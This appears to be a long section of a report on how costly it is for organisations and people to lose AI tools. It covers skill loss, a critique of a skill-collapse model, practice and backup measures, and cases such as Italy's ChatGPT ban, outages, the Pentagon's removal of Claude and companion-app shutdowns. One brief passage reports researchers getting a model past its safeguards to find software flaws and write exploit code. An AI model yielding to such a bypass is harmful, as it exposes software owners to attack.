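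Lockheed kept its factory open throughout, but the United States closed the plant that made Fogbank, a secret material in some of its nuclear warheads. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, describes what happened. The plant made Fogbank in the 1980s and stopped in the 1990s, after which the government dismantled everything except a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began refurbishing one type, the W76, and needed more Fogbank. The agency had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left.

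The agency allowed two years to relearn the process and planned to open a new plant in March 2005, but the plant opened about a year late. In March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems, and an emergency effort failed to solve them in time. The first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year behind schedule.

According to GAO, the trouble with Fogbank cost $69 million:

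| Purpose | Cost |
|---|---|
| Solving the production problems | $22 million |
| Developing a substitute material | $23 million |
| Keeping the warhead assembly plant ready for a year | $24 million |

That was about 2% of the $3.1 billion the agency then expected to spend on the W76 programme, though it leaves out the cost of building the new plant. The delay was a bigger problem than the money for a government with several years to spare. The Navy had to replace ageing parts in its old warheads while it waited.

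GAO blamed poor management as well as lost knowledge. NNSA had set an unrealistic building schedule and had stopped work at the pilot plant in 2003 to pay for other programmes. The new plant's delay almost exactly matched the delay to the warheads. In a reply included in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denies that it ever lost the recipe and says that any new plant for such a complex material would have had difficulties, but concedes that retirements made the job harder.

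Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American warheads, was less guarded. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* cites a 2009 article in the laboratory's journal, which said that the agency had lost nearly all of its institutional knowledge of Fogbank. According to the journal, production went wrong because the new plant purified one ingredient more thoroughly than the old plant had, which removed an impurity that Fogbank needed. The original workers had never known that the impurity mattered, so even perfect records of what they knew would have left it out.

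The agency was also overconfident. In 2000 it considered developing a substitute but dropped the idea, partly because it had made Fogbank before and assumed it could do so again. It had already learned from an earlier warhead programme that this assumption is often wrong.

### Navigating by the stars

The US Navy had an easier time bringing back celestial navigation because another institution still taught it. The Merchant Marine Academy had never dropped the subject, and one of its instructors shared his materials with the Naval Academy, the Los Angeles Times (2015) reported. The Navy says the Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation in 2006, though a local newspaper had reported the decision in 1998. The Navy also stopped training the fleet in 2006 and restored lessons for navigators in 2011, according to HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars*.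 The Naval Academy resumed teaching it in summer 2015.

But the Academy brought back only three hours of instruction, inside a broader navigation course. Ocean Navigator, a sailing magazine, pointed out that the syllabus left out the core of a celestial navigator's work. One person interviewed by HeraldNet thought it could take a year of classes to learn to use a sextant, which measures the height of a star above the horizon. Officers who had taken only this course could explain how the method works, but they probably could not have relied on it at sea. An organisation that says it has restored a fallback should therefore be able to show that its staff can do the task well enough and quickly enough to be useful.

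### Could the loss become permanent?

In all three cases the skill came back at least partly. Park and colleagues argue that AI could cause a loss so deep that recovery would take centuries. They base this on two equations. One describes how skill changes, and the other describes how much work people hand over to AI:

Change in skill = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

Change in delegation = γ(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + δ*D*(1 − *D*)*D̄*

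Here *H* is human skill, *D* is the share of work people delegate, and *K* is the AI's ability, each on a scale from 0 to 1. *D̄* is the average of *D* across everyone. The Greek letters are constants that set how fast each process runs.

The first part of the skill equation is learning. People learn only from the share of work they still do themselves, 1 − *D*. They learn slowly when they know almost nothing, because new knowledge builds on old, and also when they are near mastery. The small number ε, usually 0.01, allows someone with no skill to start learning. The second part is forgetting, which gets faster as people delegate more. With the values in the paper's simulations (α = 0.05 and β = 0.03), someone with a skill of 0.8 starts to get worse after delegating more than about a quarter of the work.

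In the delegation equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when everyone else is delegating. The two equations can reinforce each other, because delegating lowers people's skill, which widens the AI's lead over them and gives them a reason to delegate more.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps and found that skill collapsed once the AI's level, *K*, reached a threshold they put at about 0.85. Skill stayed above 0.80 as long as *K* was below 0.80, but it ended up at 0.59 when *K* was 0.85, 0.16 when *K* was 0.90, and 0.05 when *K* was 0.95.

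### How well does the model hold up?

The claim that recovery would take centuries does not follow from the skill equation. If people stop using AI, *D* is zero and the forgetting term disappears. Skill then takes about 5.9/α to rise from zero to 0.8, and about 1.4/α to rise from 0.5 to 0.8. Park and colleagues say that recovery takes around 1/(αε), which is 100/α. That figure uses a complete beginner's very slow pace and ignores how quickly learning speeds up. In their supplement, they say it would take about 2,000 steps to reach a skill of 0.5 with α at 0.05, but their own equation gives 92. Elsewhere in the paper they put the recovery time at 78.

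The answer also depends on α, and the paper uses three different values for it.

| Where the paper uses it | α | Time from 0 to 0.8 | Time from 0.5 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the four studies of skill | 1 | 6 sessions, weeks or months | 1.4 sessions, weeks or months |
| Simulations | 0.05 | 119 steps | 27 steps |
| Fitting school test scores | 0.013 | About 460 years | 105 years |

The last row is calculated on the assumption that the school data are in years, and it is the only row that gives a result in centuries. It also implies that a child who never used a computer would need over 400 years to become good at mathematics, so the α in that row isn't a measure of how fast people learn.

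In the model, people who stay unskilled for long do so mainly because they keep delegating. Someone who hands everything to AI gets no practice, and the worse they become, the more sense it makes to keep using it. This form of lock-in removes the reason to relearn but leaves the ability to relearn intact. A ban or a long outage would force people to practise again, though they would struggle in the meantime and would need somebody to teach them, which the model includes only through ε.

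The 0.85 threshold is also shaky. In the paper's equations without random noise, people who begin with high skill and delegate very little stay skilled as long as the AI is worse than a perfect human (*K* below 1). The simulations add noise and start people at a skill of about 0.8, already delegating a tenth of their work. A workforce that started out better trained might have a higher threshold. The simulations also include a setting for the range of tasks AI can do, which appears in neither equation.

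The data cannot settle the matter because any model of decline could match a single result from each of the four studies. Park and colleagues also turned some results into losses of skill that the original researchers had not measured, counting the failure of 38% of pilots on a simulator task as a 38% decline and converting a correlation among 13 drivers into a 30% decline.

The school scores provide more data points, 102 in total, and the model fits them well with only three adjustable parameters. But the model uses the internet as a stand-in for AI, and many other things affect how children do in mathematics. The average score in richer countries fell by 28 points between 2003 and 2022, and 17 points of that drop came after 2018, a period that included the pandemic school closures.

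Park and colleagues estimate *K* for real AI systems by comparing their exam results with those of human experts. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, or 0.83 with a corrected score on the bar exam, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. If the threshold is right, AI passed it years ago and human skill should now be heading towards collapse. The experiments with students and doctors showed nothing so severe, but Park and colleagues don't say how long a step lasts in real time, so we can't say whether the prediction has failed or is not due yet. A high exam score also doesn't mean that an AI can do the whole job. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis and propose testing it by measuring how people recover after losing AI.

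### What would regular practice cost?

Making people do some of their work without AI is a plausible idea on its own, and the model supports it. Park and colleagues simulated this with an AI at 0.90. The table shows their results alongside the cost to the firm that produces 130 a year with AI and 100 without it.

| Share of work done without AI | Long-run skill in the simulations | Annual output the firm gives up |
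|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.16 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 3 |
| 20% | 0.31 | 6 |
| 30% | 0.42 | 9 |
| 40% | 0.53 | 12 |

In the simulations, requiring one day a week without AI preserves 92% more skill than no requirement, but still leaves people with less than a third of full skill. If the model is right, a light requirement does not achieve much. Less practice than the model implies may be enough if it is too pessimistic, but a manager cannot determine from the simulations whether it is.

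Practice may cost the firm more than it saves, even if it works perfectly. Suppose losing the AI would bring a total excess exit cost of 15, as in the earlier example of a two-year recovery. Practising one day a week costs 6 a year, so it would be worthwhile only if the firm had at least a 40% chance of losing its AI each year. Practising one day a month costs about 1.4 a year and would be worthwhile at an annual risk of about 10%. This calculation includes only the firm's own losses. If a hospital or an electricity grid fails, other people suffer as well, so a government may reasonably require more practice than the owners would choose.

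Aviation already has such requirements. American airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Since 2019, airlines have also had to train them in simulators to fly departures and arrivals by hand and to cope without a reliable airspeed reading. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), also issued alerts in 2013 and 2017 encouraging hand flying on ordinary flights. These alerts are only recommendations, although Park and colleagues describe them as in effect a mandatory practice policy.

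Nobody has run an experiment to find out how many accidents these measures prevent, but there is some evidence that recent practice matters. In a 2016 study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann, 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who land less often, generally flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Practice should probably also cover the mental tasks that the pilots in Casner's study struggled with.

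Airlines can do this fairly cheaply because the pilots are in the cockpit anyway. On a clear day they can switch off the autopilot and fly the approach themselves. The insurer has only two clerks left, so it would have to hire more people or accept a backlog before it could let them practise. A firm can therefore start regular practice more easily before it cuts staff than afterwards.

### Drills and written procedures

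How much skill people preserve through drills, which are short rehearsals of what to do if the AI fails, depends on how often they repeat them. In a trial published in 2019, Anderson, Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned hospital staff to practise cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) at different intervals. After a year, 58% of those who practised monthly could perform excellent CPR, compared with 26% of those who practised every three months and 15% of those who practised once a year. Writing a legal argument or diagnosing a patient may take longer to relearn than CPR, which is a short physical task.

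An annual drill is still useful for finding out what is missing. The insurer might discover that nobody can open the old templates or that the payment system accepts only instructions from the AI. It would also measure how many letters its staff can actually write and could compare the number from year to year. The drill would take a day's work and delay some letters.

Written procedures are cheaper still, but they work only if somebody can follow them. They should help most with routine tasks such as filling in a form, and least where good work depends on judgement or on things nobody has put into words, as in the extreme case of Fogbank. Firms also have to update their procedures whenever the work changes, which is easy to neglect when the AI is doing the work. A drill is the best way to find out whether the procedures are up to date.

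### Spare suppliers and spare people

Contracts with several AI suppliers protect a firm if one of them fails, as they protected the Pentagon when it removed Claude. For the insurer, a second supplier would probably cost much less than eight more clerks. But it would not help if the law banned using AI to write to claimants, or if every supplier's model had the same fault.

Keeping skilled staff is a firm's strongest protection against losing their skills, and usually the most expensive. The American government spent $24 million on keeping its warhead assembly plant ready for a year, which included maintaining the technicians' skills. Benkard suggests that a manufacturer may do better to keep underused workers through a slump than to lay them off and train new ones later. A firm that has replaced people with AI, unlike a manufacturer in a slump, doesn't expect to need them again, so it would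 be paying to keep them only as insurance.

Employers can avoid some of this cost by giving the retained staff other useful work. The insurer could move its former letter writers to claims or sales and bring them back for one day a month. Training new staff without AI before they start using it would help too, although they would be less productive at first. Beginners may not need to avoid AI altogether, since an AI tutor that gave hints prevented most of the harm in the Turkish school.

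Firms could also share a reserve of trained staff, much as the Navy borrowed teaching materials from the Merchant Marine Academy. Ten insurers of the same size could each pay for one clerk, forming a shared team of ten who regularly practice writing letters without AI. The team could write all 200 of one insurer's daily letters if that insurer lost its AI, but only a tenth of the letters needed if all ten lost it in the same week.

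## What happened when AI was taken away?

People have lost access to AI tools many times, because a government banned one, a supplier retired one or a service broke down. Some losses lasted an hour and others were permanent. They are the best available evidence of the harm withdrawal might do, but that harm depends on how much notice people have and what they can use instead.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

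At the start of April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, arguing that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting people's personal data to train it. Users had no warning. The authority lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared over 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Programmers who listed an employer or other organisation normally made a release, a version of a program packaged for other people to install, on about 2.4% of days. The ban reduced that by 1.2 percentage points among the Italians in the first two working days. The paper reported this as a fall of around 50% in output, but these programmers' other output did not clearly change, and neither did anything among programmers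 who listed no organisation. The gap in releases had closed by the third working day.

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a larger study of over 36,000 users that found no overall change in how much the Italians produced. Less experienced users, those who joined GitHub in 2017 or later, did slightly better. They became about 2 percentage points more likely to produce something on a given day, compared with an average of 23%, and project owners accepted more of their changes. The clearest loss was in closing issues, the faults and requests listed for a project. Users closed an issue on about 1.4% of days, and the ban cut that by roughly a third.

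Beginners may have improved without ChatGPT because it was often wrong in early 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. ChatGPT may also have distracted beginners. The ban fell just before Easter, when working patterns change, but a check on the same week of the previous year found no similar effect.

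Italians also had other tools. GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, kept working. Kreitmeir and Raschky also list Claude and Google's Bard as alternatives, although Google then offered Bard only in the United States and Britain. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped in the days after the ban.

ChatGPT had been out for only four months, so hardly any firm had cut staff because of it and few programmers had had time to get out of practice. The ban is therefore weak evidence about excess exit cost, even for people who obeyed it. It is also a poor guide to what a ban would do now that AI agents write whole programs.

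*Boardwalk Empire* (2024), a survey of the economics of AI, reports a much more dramatic effect, with Italian shares losing between 1.3% and 1.8% of their value within a week of the ban, compared with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. Banks and energy companies make up much of the Italian market, and losing a four-month-old chatbot for a few weeks probably didn't do them that much harm. Something else that week seems a likelier cause.

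### When the service breaks down

Outages come without warning, but users expect them to end within hours, so many can wait. In a 2025 paper, Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao used ChatGPT outages to study share trading. Trading volume fell while ChatGPT was down, and it fell more for companies that had just released news, which suggests that some investors were using the chatbot to interpret that news. These investors may not have been worse off, since private investors who trade a lot tend to earn less than those who trade little. Anyone who still wanted to trade could read the announcement unaided or come back later.

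Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, built a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI and cloud suppliers since January 2025 and compared it with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Some traders there use bots, programs that look for price gaps between exchanges and trade on them within seconds. The blockchain records both the release of a new bot and its trades, so Wu could check separately whether an outage interrupted the writing of bots or their trading.

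On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of traders releasing a new bot fell to 67% of its usual level. It was 82% the next day, 66% on the third day and 123% on the fourth, probably because traders were finishing delayed work. The four-day total was about 15% below normal. Bots that were already running made about as many of these trades as usual, which fits the earlier point that a firm losing its AI coding tools would notice little at first.

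The 15% figure is uncertain, and one of Wu's two margins of error includes no loss. Wu also could not see which traders used AI. On a second blockchain, Base, bot traders released less new code during OpenAI's outages. But the hourly number of new bots there did not fall when Wu counted the outages of all 17 companies that make their own models.

Most traders can postpone a new bot until Thursday. The insurer that uses AI to draft its letters has less spare time, because its two clerks need the whole day to check 200 drafts. If the AI failed for half a day, they could write 20 letters by hand instead of checking 100. They would end the day 80 letters behind and each need about three hours of overtime to catch up. An outage does little harm when people can catch up later, so Wu's result may not apply to a help desk or a hospital. However, the call-centre workers described earlier did cope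 with outages, and still worked faster than they had before they had the assistant.

Outages seem to have become more common. Ookla, which runs the fault-reporting website Downdetector, counted six major disruption days at the leading AI services in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026). A day counts as a major disruption for a service when its users send in more than ten times the normal number of reports. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two, and a day on which two services were disrupted counts twice. Ookla counts complaints rather than hours of lost service, so a short failure on a busy morning may produce a higher count than a long one at night.

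A firm with two suppliers is in trouble only if both fail at the same time. Wu's registry lists 887 hours of disruption at OpenAI and 838 at Anthropic over 22 months, counting only failures that lasted between an hour and a day. That is a little over 5% of the time for each, though many of these failures affected only part of the service. If the two suppliers' failures were unrelated, both would be disrupted about 0.3% of the time, or roughly 25 hours a year. But their failures are probably related. Suppliers gave a cause for only a few failures, but 27% of those began at a cloud company that the supplier relied on, and several suppliers may rent computers from the same one. Users who leave a broken service may also overload the one they switch to.

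OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had overlapping disruptions for two to three hours in early September 2026, according to ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* Johnny Yu, an analyst at the research company IDC, told ITPro that firms that rely heavily on AI have few ways to guarantee service. He recommended arranging to use several models, but said that, as far as he knew, a firm could not simply transfer a conversation in progress from one to another. Nobody seems to have measured what the September failures cost. Firms that used Google's models or ran an open-weight model on their own computers could presumably have kept working.

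### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 in June 2026. Three days later, at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, it received an order from the American government barring foreign nationals from using either model, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, so it switched both models off for everyone.

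The government was worried that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model look for flaws in software and, in one instance, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic added a filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Fortune (2026) reports that the government first gave Mythos 5 back to "certain trusted partners" two weeks after the order. It then lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

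Anthropic's other models stayed available, as did those of its rivals. Anthropic said that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, though it had a motive to say so because it wanted the order lifted. A firm might still have found Opus 4.8 worse at its own work. But customers had had only three days to get used to Fable 5, so most could go back to what they had used the week before. Nobody has published measurements of the effect on their work. The suspension shows that a government can have a model switched off within hours, but it is almost no guide to how disruptive that would be after several years of use.

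### The Pentagon removes Claude

The Pentagon had more time to give up Claude but far more to undo. In early 2026 Anthropic was the only AI company whose models ran on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Anthropic wanted guarantees that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose.

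After talks broke down, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February that the Pentagon would stop using Anthropic's products within six months. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the US military kept using Claude in the war. A memo of 6 March gave commanders and contractors 180 days to stop using the products, with exemptions only for critical work that had no viable alternative.

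New software has to pass a security certification before it can run on military networks. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said recertification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaced an existing one, according to a Reuters report in Military Times. There was also a lot of software to rebuild. Maven, Palantir's platform for organising intelligence and helping to choose targets, used many instructions and automated tasks that people had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

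Some Pentagon staff went back to searching large datasets by hand, using tools such as Microsoft Excel. This is one of the few known cases of an organisation returning to older methods after losing an AI model, and it suggests that the Pentagon could still do some of the work without the model. An official called the change wasteful, but there are no figures for how much longer the work took.

The notice period was less useful because many people did not believe the ban would last. Some staff deliberately delayed replacing Claude, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same in the hope of a settlement. They had some reason to wait, since Anthropic was fighting the government in court. A judge in California sided with the company on 27 August over wider federal restrictions, as MeriTalk reports, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the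 Pentagon's right to exclude it.

Officials and users disagree about when the Pentagon stopped using Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the move was complete and that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". But several people told the BBC that the Pentagon was still using Claude in late September, for intelligence work and for operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in Maven. The BBC's report, carried by MyJoyOnline, relies on former officials and contractors, some of whom may have had out-of-date information or preferred Claude. Michael had a reason to make the change sound easy. Palantir may have replaced Claude in its main product while some users kept their own connections to Claude,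 which would explain part of the disagreement, but nobody has confirmed this.

On 5 October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. That was 220 days after Hegseth's announcement and more than five weeks after his deadline, but much sooner than Saunders's estimate implied. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, took the delay as a sign that AI is painful to remove once an organisation has built it into other systems.

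It is unclear whether the replacements are better or worse. Michael said that people using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. One contractor had told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The Pentagon has not published a comparison or the cost of the change.

The Pentagon did not intend to use less AI. Michael said that its mistake had been to rely on a single model, and it signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI. One American official at the conference where he spoke had told staff to put all their work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Analysts with spreadsheets could hardly have replaced AI altogether. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the armed forces were processing about a thousand potential targets a day, with AI doing work that used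 to take people days.

### Losing a companion

Even a change of model can distress some people. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within about a week, OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for paying customers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the sudden removal a mistake. When OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, it gave about two weeks' notice and said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That could still be several hundred thousand people, and the share was low partly because GPT-4o was available only to those who paid and picked it from a menu.

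Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend or partner, made a similar change in February 2023, when it stopped its chatbots from taking part in erotic role-play. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that users' posts on Reddit became more negative. Many users felt the company had replaced their companion with someone else. In March, Replika restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

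Another companion app, Soulmate, shut down in September 2023 after about a week's notice. The communication researcher Jaime Banks surveyed several dozen of its users, whose reactions ranged from indifference to grief. Some tried to recreate their companion on another app. People who answer such a survey, or who post about their loss online, are probably more upset than the average user.

Character.AI gave more notice before it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It announced the change in late October 2025, limited these conversations to two hours a day, and ended them about four weeks after the announcement. Reducing use gradually gives teenagers time to find other company, but nobody has yet shown that it helps.

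For people who lose an AI companion, the excess exit cost would be how much lonelier they ended up than if they had never used a companion app. None of these studies measured it, but it could be large for someone who had stopped seeing friends and close to zero for someone who had no friends to begin with.

### Programmers who would rather not work without AI

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that withholding AI had become difficult even in an experiment. It was following up its 2025 study, in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI. In both studies, programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

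In February 2026, METR reported that more programmers were refusing to take part in its study because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they had left some tasks off the list to avoid doing them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so some of those who refused may have done so because of the money. But low pay does not explain why people who had accepted it held back particular tasks.

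METR's rule covered every supplier, so these programmers would have had to work without AI. Their reluctance does not show that they had lost any skill. A programmer who can do a ten-hour task in two hours with AI has good reason to avoid doing it by hand, even if it would take no longer than it did before AI. The loss would then consist entirely of forgone benefit. The programmers probably held back the tasks where AI helps most, so METR expects its new estimates of AI's benefit to be too low. Researchers measuring excess exit cost will have the same problem, because the people who would suffer most without AI are the least likely to volunteer.

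### Mostly the cost of switching

Most of these cases show only how disruptive it was to switch or wait briefly, because people could still turn to other AI. Germany's loss of Russian gas was similar, since Germany mostly replaced it with gas from elsewhere.

| What people lost | Notice | Substitutes | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, about four weeks in 2023 | None | Copilot, VPNs | No overall change in programmers' output, but fewer issues closed |
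| ChatGPT, during outages | None | Other chatbots, waiting | Less share trading |
| OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, for eight hours | None | Other suppliers, waiting | About 15% fewer traders releasing bots over four days (borderline) |
| A call centre's AI assistant, during outages | None | Apparently no other AI | Workers still faster than before they had it |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together, two to three hours in September 2026 | None | Other suppliers, open-weight models | Not measured |
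| Fable 5, 19 days in 2026 | None | Anthropic's other models, rivals | Not measured |
| Claude at the Pentagon, permanently | Six months, though removal took about seven | ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini, some manual work | No figures, but staff reported lost productivity |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | None in 2025, two weeks in 2026 | Newer models | Protests, and a temporary return |
| Erotic role-play on Replika | None | Other apps | More negative posts |
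| Soulmate, permanently | About a week | Other companion apps | From indifference to grief |
| Open-ended chats for under-18s on Character.AI | About four weeks | Other chatbots | Not measured |
| All AI, for some tasks in METR's experiment | Known in advance | None | 30% to 50% of programmers held back some tasks |

Only the call centre and METR's experiment clearly left people to do the work without AI. The call-centre workers did well, but they had kept dealing with customers themselves while they had AI. The loss that METR's programmers were avoiding may have been only the benefit AI would have given them. No organisation in the table cut its staff because of AI and then lost all of its AI, which is the situation in which the insurer would have its backlog of 160 letters a day.

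The cases are also not a random sample. The Pentagon's memo allowed exemptions where no alternative existed, so the uses hardest to replace were the most likely to escape the ban. Governments and suppliers in general are probably more willing to take AI away where people have something else to use, which would make the recorded disruption smaller than that of a complete withdrawal. Outages may overstate the disruption, because they come without warning, while a planned withdrawal would give people time to retrain and hire.

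## Where does the comparison with fossil fuels hold, and where does it fail?

Few people have yet had to give up AI altogether, so estimates of how hard that could become must draw on other technologies. Researchers have studied lock-in to fossil fuels more closely than lock-in to most other technologies, but AI only partly resembles fossil fuels.

| Feature | Fossil fuels | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Life of the equipment | Decades for power plants | A few years for chips, decades for buildings |
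| What users lose on exit | Mainly the remaining value of plants, boilers and cars | Mainly output, and work their staff can no longer do unaided |
| Substitutes | Other energy sources, some of them getting cheaper | People and ordinary software |
| Who can switch it off | Plant owners, fuel suppliers, governments | Suppliers and governments for hosted models, but nobody centrally for downloaded ones |
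| How fast use spreads | Over decades | Over a few years |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly people elsewhere or in the future | Users themselves, beginners looking for work, people near mines and data centres |
| Who defends it | Fuel, power and car companies, their workers, drivers | AI, chip and cloud companies, their investors, some gas companies |

### What the two have in common

Robbins and van Wynsberghe (2022), in *Our New Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, applied carbon lock-in to AI seven months before the release of ChatGPT. They argued that AI was becoming infrastructure that other services depend on, like the electricity grid. They used several tests for infrastructure from the sociologist Susan Leigh Star: it is embedded in other things, people notice it only when it breaks, and it builds on earlier systems, as the early internet used telephone lines. AI passes all of these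 tests. They therefore warned that society could become locked in to AI and to the mines, sensors, data networks and electricity it depends on.

Their paper does not measure how dependent anyone is. One of its examples is a Facebook outage in 2021 that left many businesses in Ghana unable to function. Facebook uses AI to sort posts and place advertisements, but those businesses had probably lost contact with their customers, which is a different problem from losing AI.

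*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an expert assessment for the German Informatics Society, points to expensive equipment that is hard to replace, the first of Seto's three types of lock-in. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker also think that researchers and teachers have come to treat very large models as the normal way to build AI, and that regulators concentrate on AI's direct energy use and neglect its wider effects. They draw on a literature review and six interviews, which they treat as illustrations. The preference for large models matters less here, because moving to a smaller one involves only a switching cost.

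The investment growing around AI resembles what Unruh described around the car. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that five technology companies now invest more than the whole world invests in producing oil and natural gas. Gabbatiss (2026) reports in *AI boom means US is now 'investing more' in fossil-fuel power* that spending on grids, equipment and power stations to supply data centres reached $105 billion in 2025. Amazon's head, Andy Jassy, told shareholders in 2026 that OpenAI had committed over $100 billion to the company. All these investors would lose money if people gave up AI.

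Companies with so much at stake lobby governments. Schön and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act, whose final negotiations weakened environmental rules that the European Parliament had proposed. They see this as a sign of corporate influence, though some governments had their own reasons for wanting lighter rules. Lobbyists can also lose, as Germany's power companies did over renewable energy. In August 2026 Fortune reported that the governor of Texas, a state that had welcomed data centres, had announced a pause in approving them.

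Greater efficiency can deepen dependence on both fossil fuels and AI. In 1865 the economist William Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased the demand for coal. Schön and colleagues describe a similar effect at Meta, where AI became much more efficient but used more electricity overall because engineers found new uses for it. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten each year, according to the IEA, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. Habit adds to the dependence, as office workers come to rely on chatbots much as commuters rely on their cars.

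Burning fossil fuels also harms people who had no say in it, many of them not yet born. Schön and colleagues argue that AI's environmental damage falls mainly on poorer countries while richer ones get most of the benefit, which makes the damage easy for developers to ignore. Skill loss is partly an exception, because the insurer would suffer from its own backlog of letters and so has a selfish reason to keep its clerks in practice, whereas the owner of a coal plant bears almost none of the climate damage it causes. Firms have less of a selfish reason to train beginners. A firm that stops hiring them saves money now, and much of the cost falls years later on other firms that would have hired them once trained.

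### How long chips and power plants last

Short-lived equipment should make a technology easier to leave, since its owners have less to write off. Estimates of how long AI chips last vary by source. Jassy's letter gives Amazon's figures, and *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) describes practice at Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Tully (2026), in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*, reports a shorter estimate by Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates, based on when a chip stops earning enough to cover its costs. For power plants, the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) gives the design life of the most common type of large gas plant. The EIA also gives the age of American coal units in *Of the operating U.S. coal-fired power plants, 28% plan to retire*, and S&P Global quotes the EIA's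 figure for units due to close in 2024.

| Equipment | Years | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | About 3 | Profitable life, Brightman's estimate |
| AI chips and servers | 5 to 6 | Useful life, Amazon |
| AI chips | 5 to 6, then several more of lighter use | Practice at Jean Zay |
| Data-centre cooling | 20 | Technical life at Jean Zay |
| Data-centre power supply | 25 | Technical life at Jean Zay |
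| Data-centre buildings | Over 30 | Useful life, Amazon |
| Combined-cycle gas plants | 25 to 30, often extendable | Design life, EIA |
| US coal units | 45 | Average age of units running in 2021, EIA |
| US coal units | Almost 54 | Average age of units due to close in 2024, EIA |

Brightman's figures for the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, show a profit of $36,000 in its second year and a loss of more than $4,400 in its fourth. The chip still works by then, but newer ones do far more with the same electricity. Amazon assumes a longer life for its servers than these figures suggest, but in January 2025 it cut the assumed life of some from six years to five, citing rapid progress in AI, according to a company filing quoted in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*.

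Second-hand prices of older AI chips have also fallen steeply. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) found that by March 2026 the V100, an Nvidia chip released in 2017, had lost 99.4% of its value and sold for $60 on eBay. The A100, released in 2020, had lost 84.2%. Owners may have recovered their money long before then. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates that the revenues and profits of a new data centre typically exceed the initial outlay within a few quarters.

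Advance notice of a ban helps owners much more when their equipment has a short life. If AI chips last six years, the earlier calculation for power plants and cars implies that owners given three years' notice would lose 25% as much use as they would with no notice. For gas plants that last 30 years, the figure is 81%. The calculation assumes equal numbers of every age, but most AI chips are new because companies have bought so many recently. If purchases had doubled every year, the figure for chips would be about 38%, still less than half the figure for gas plants.

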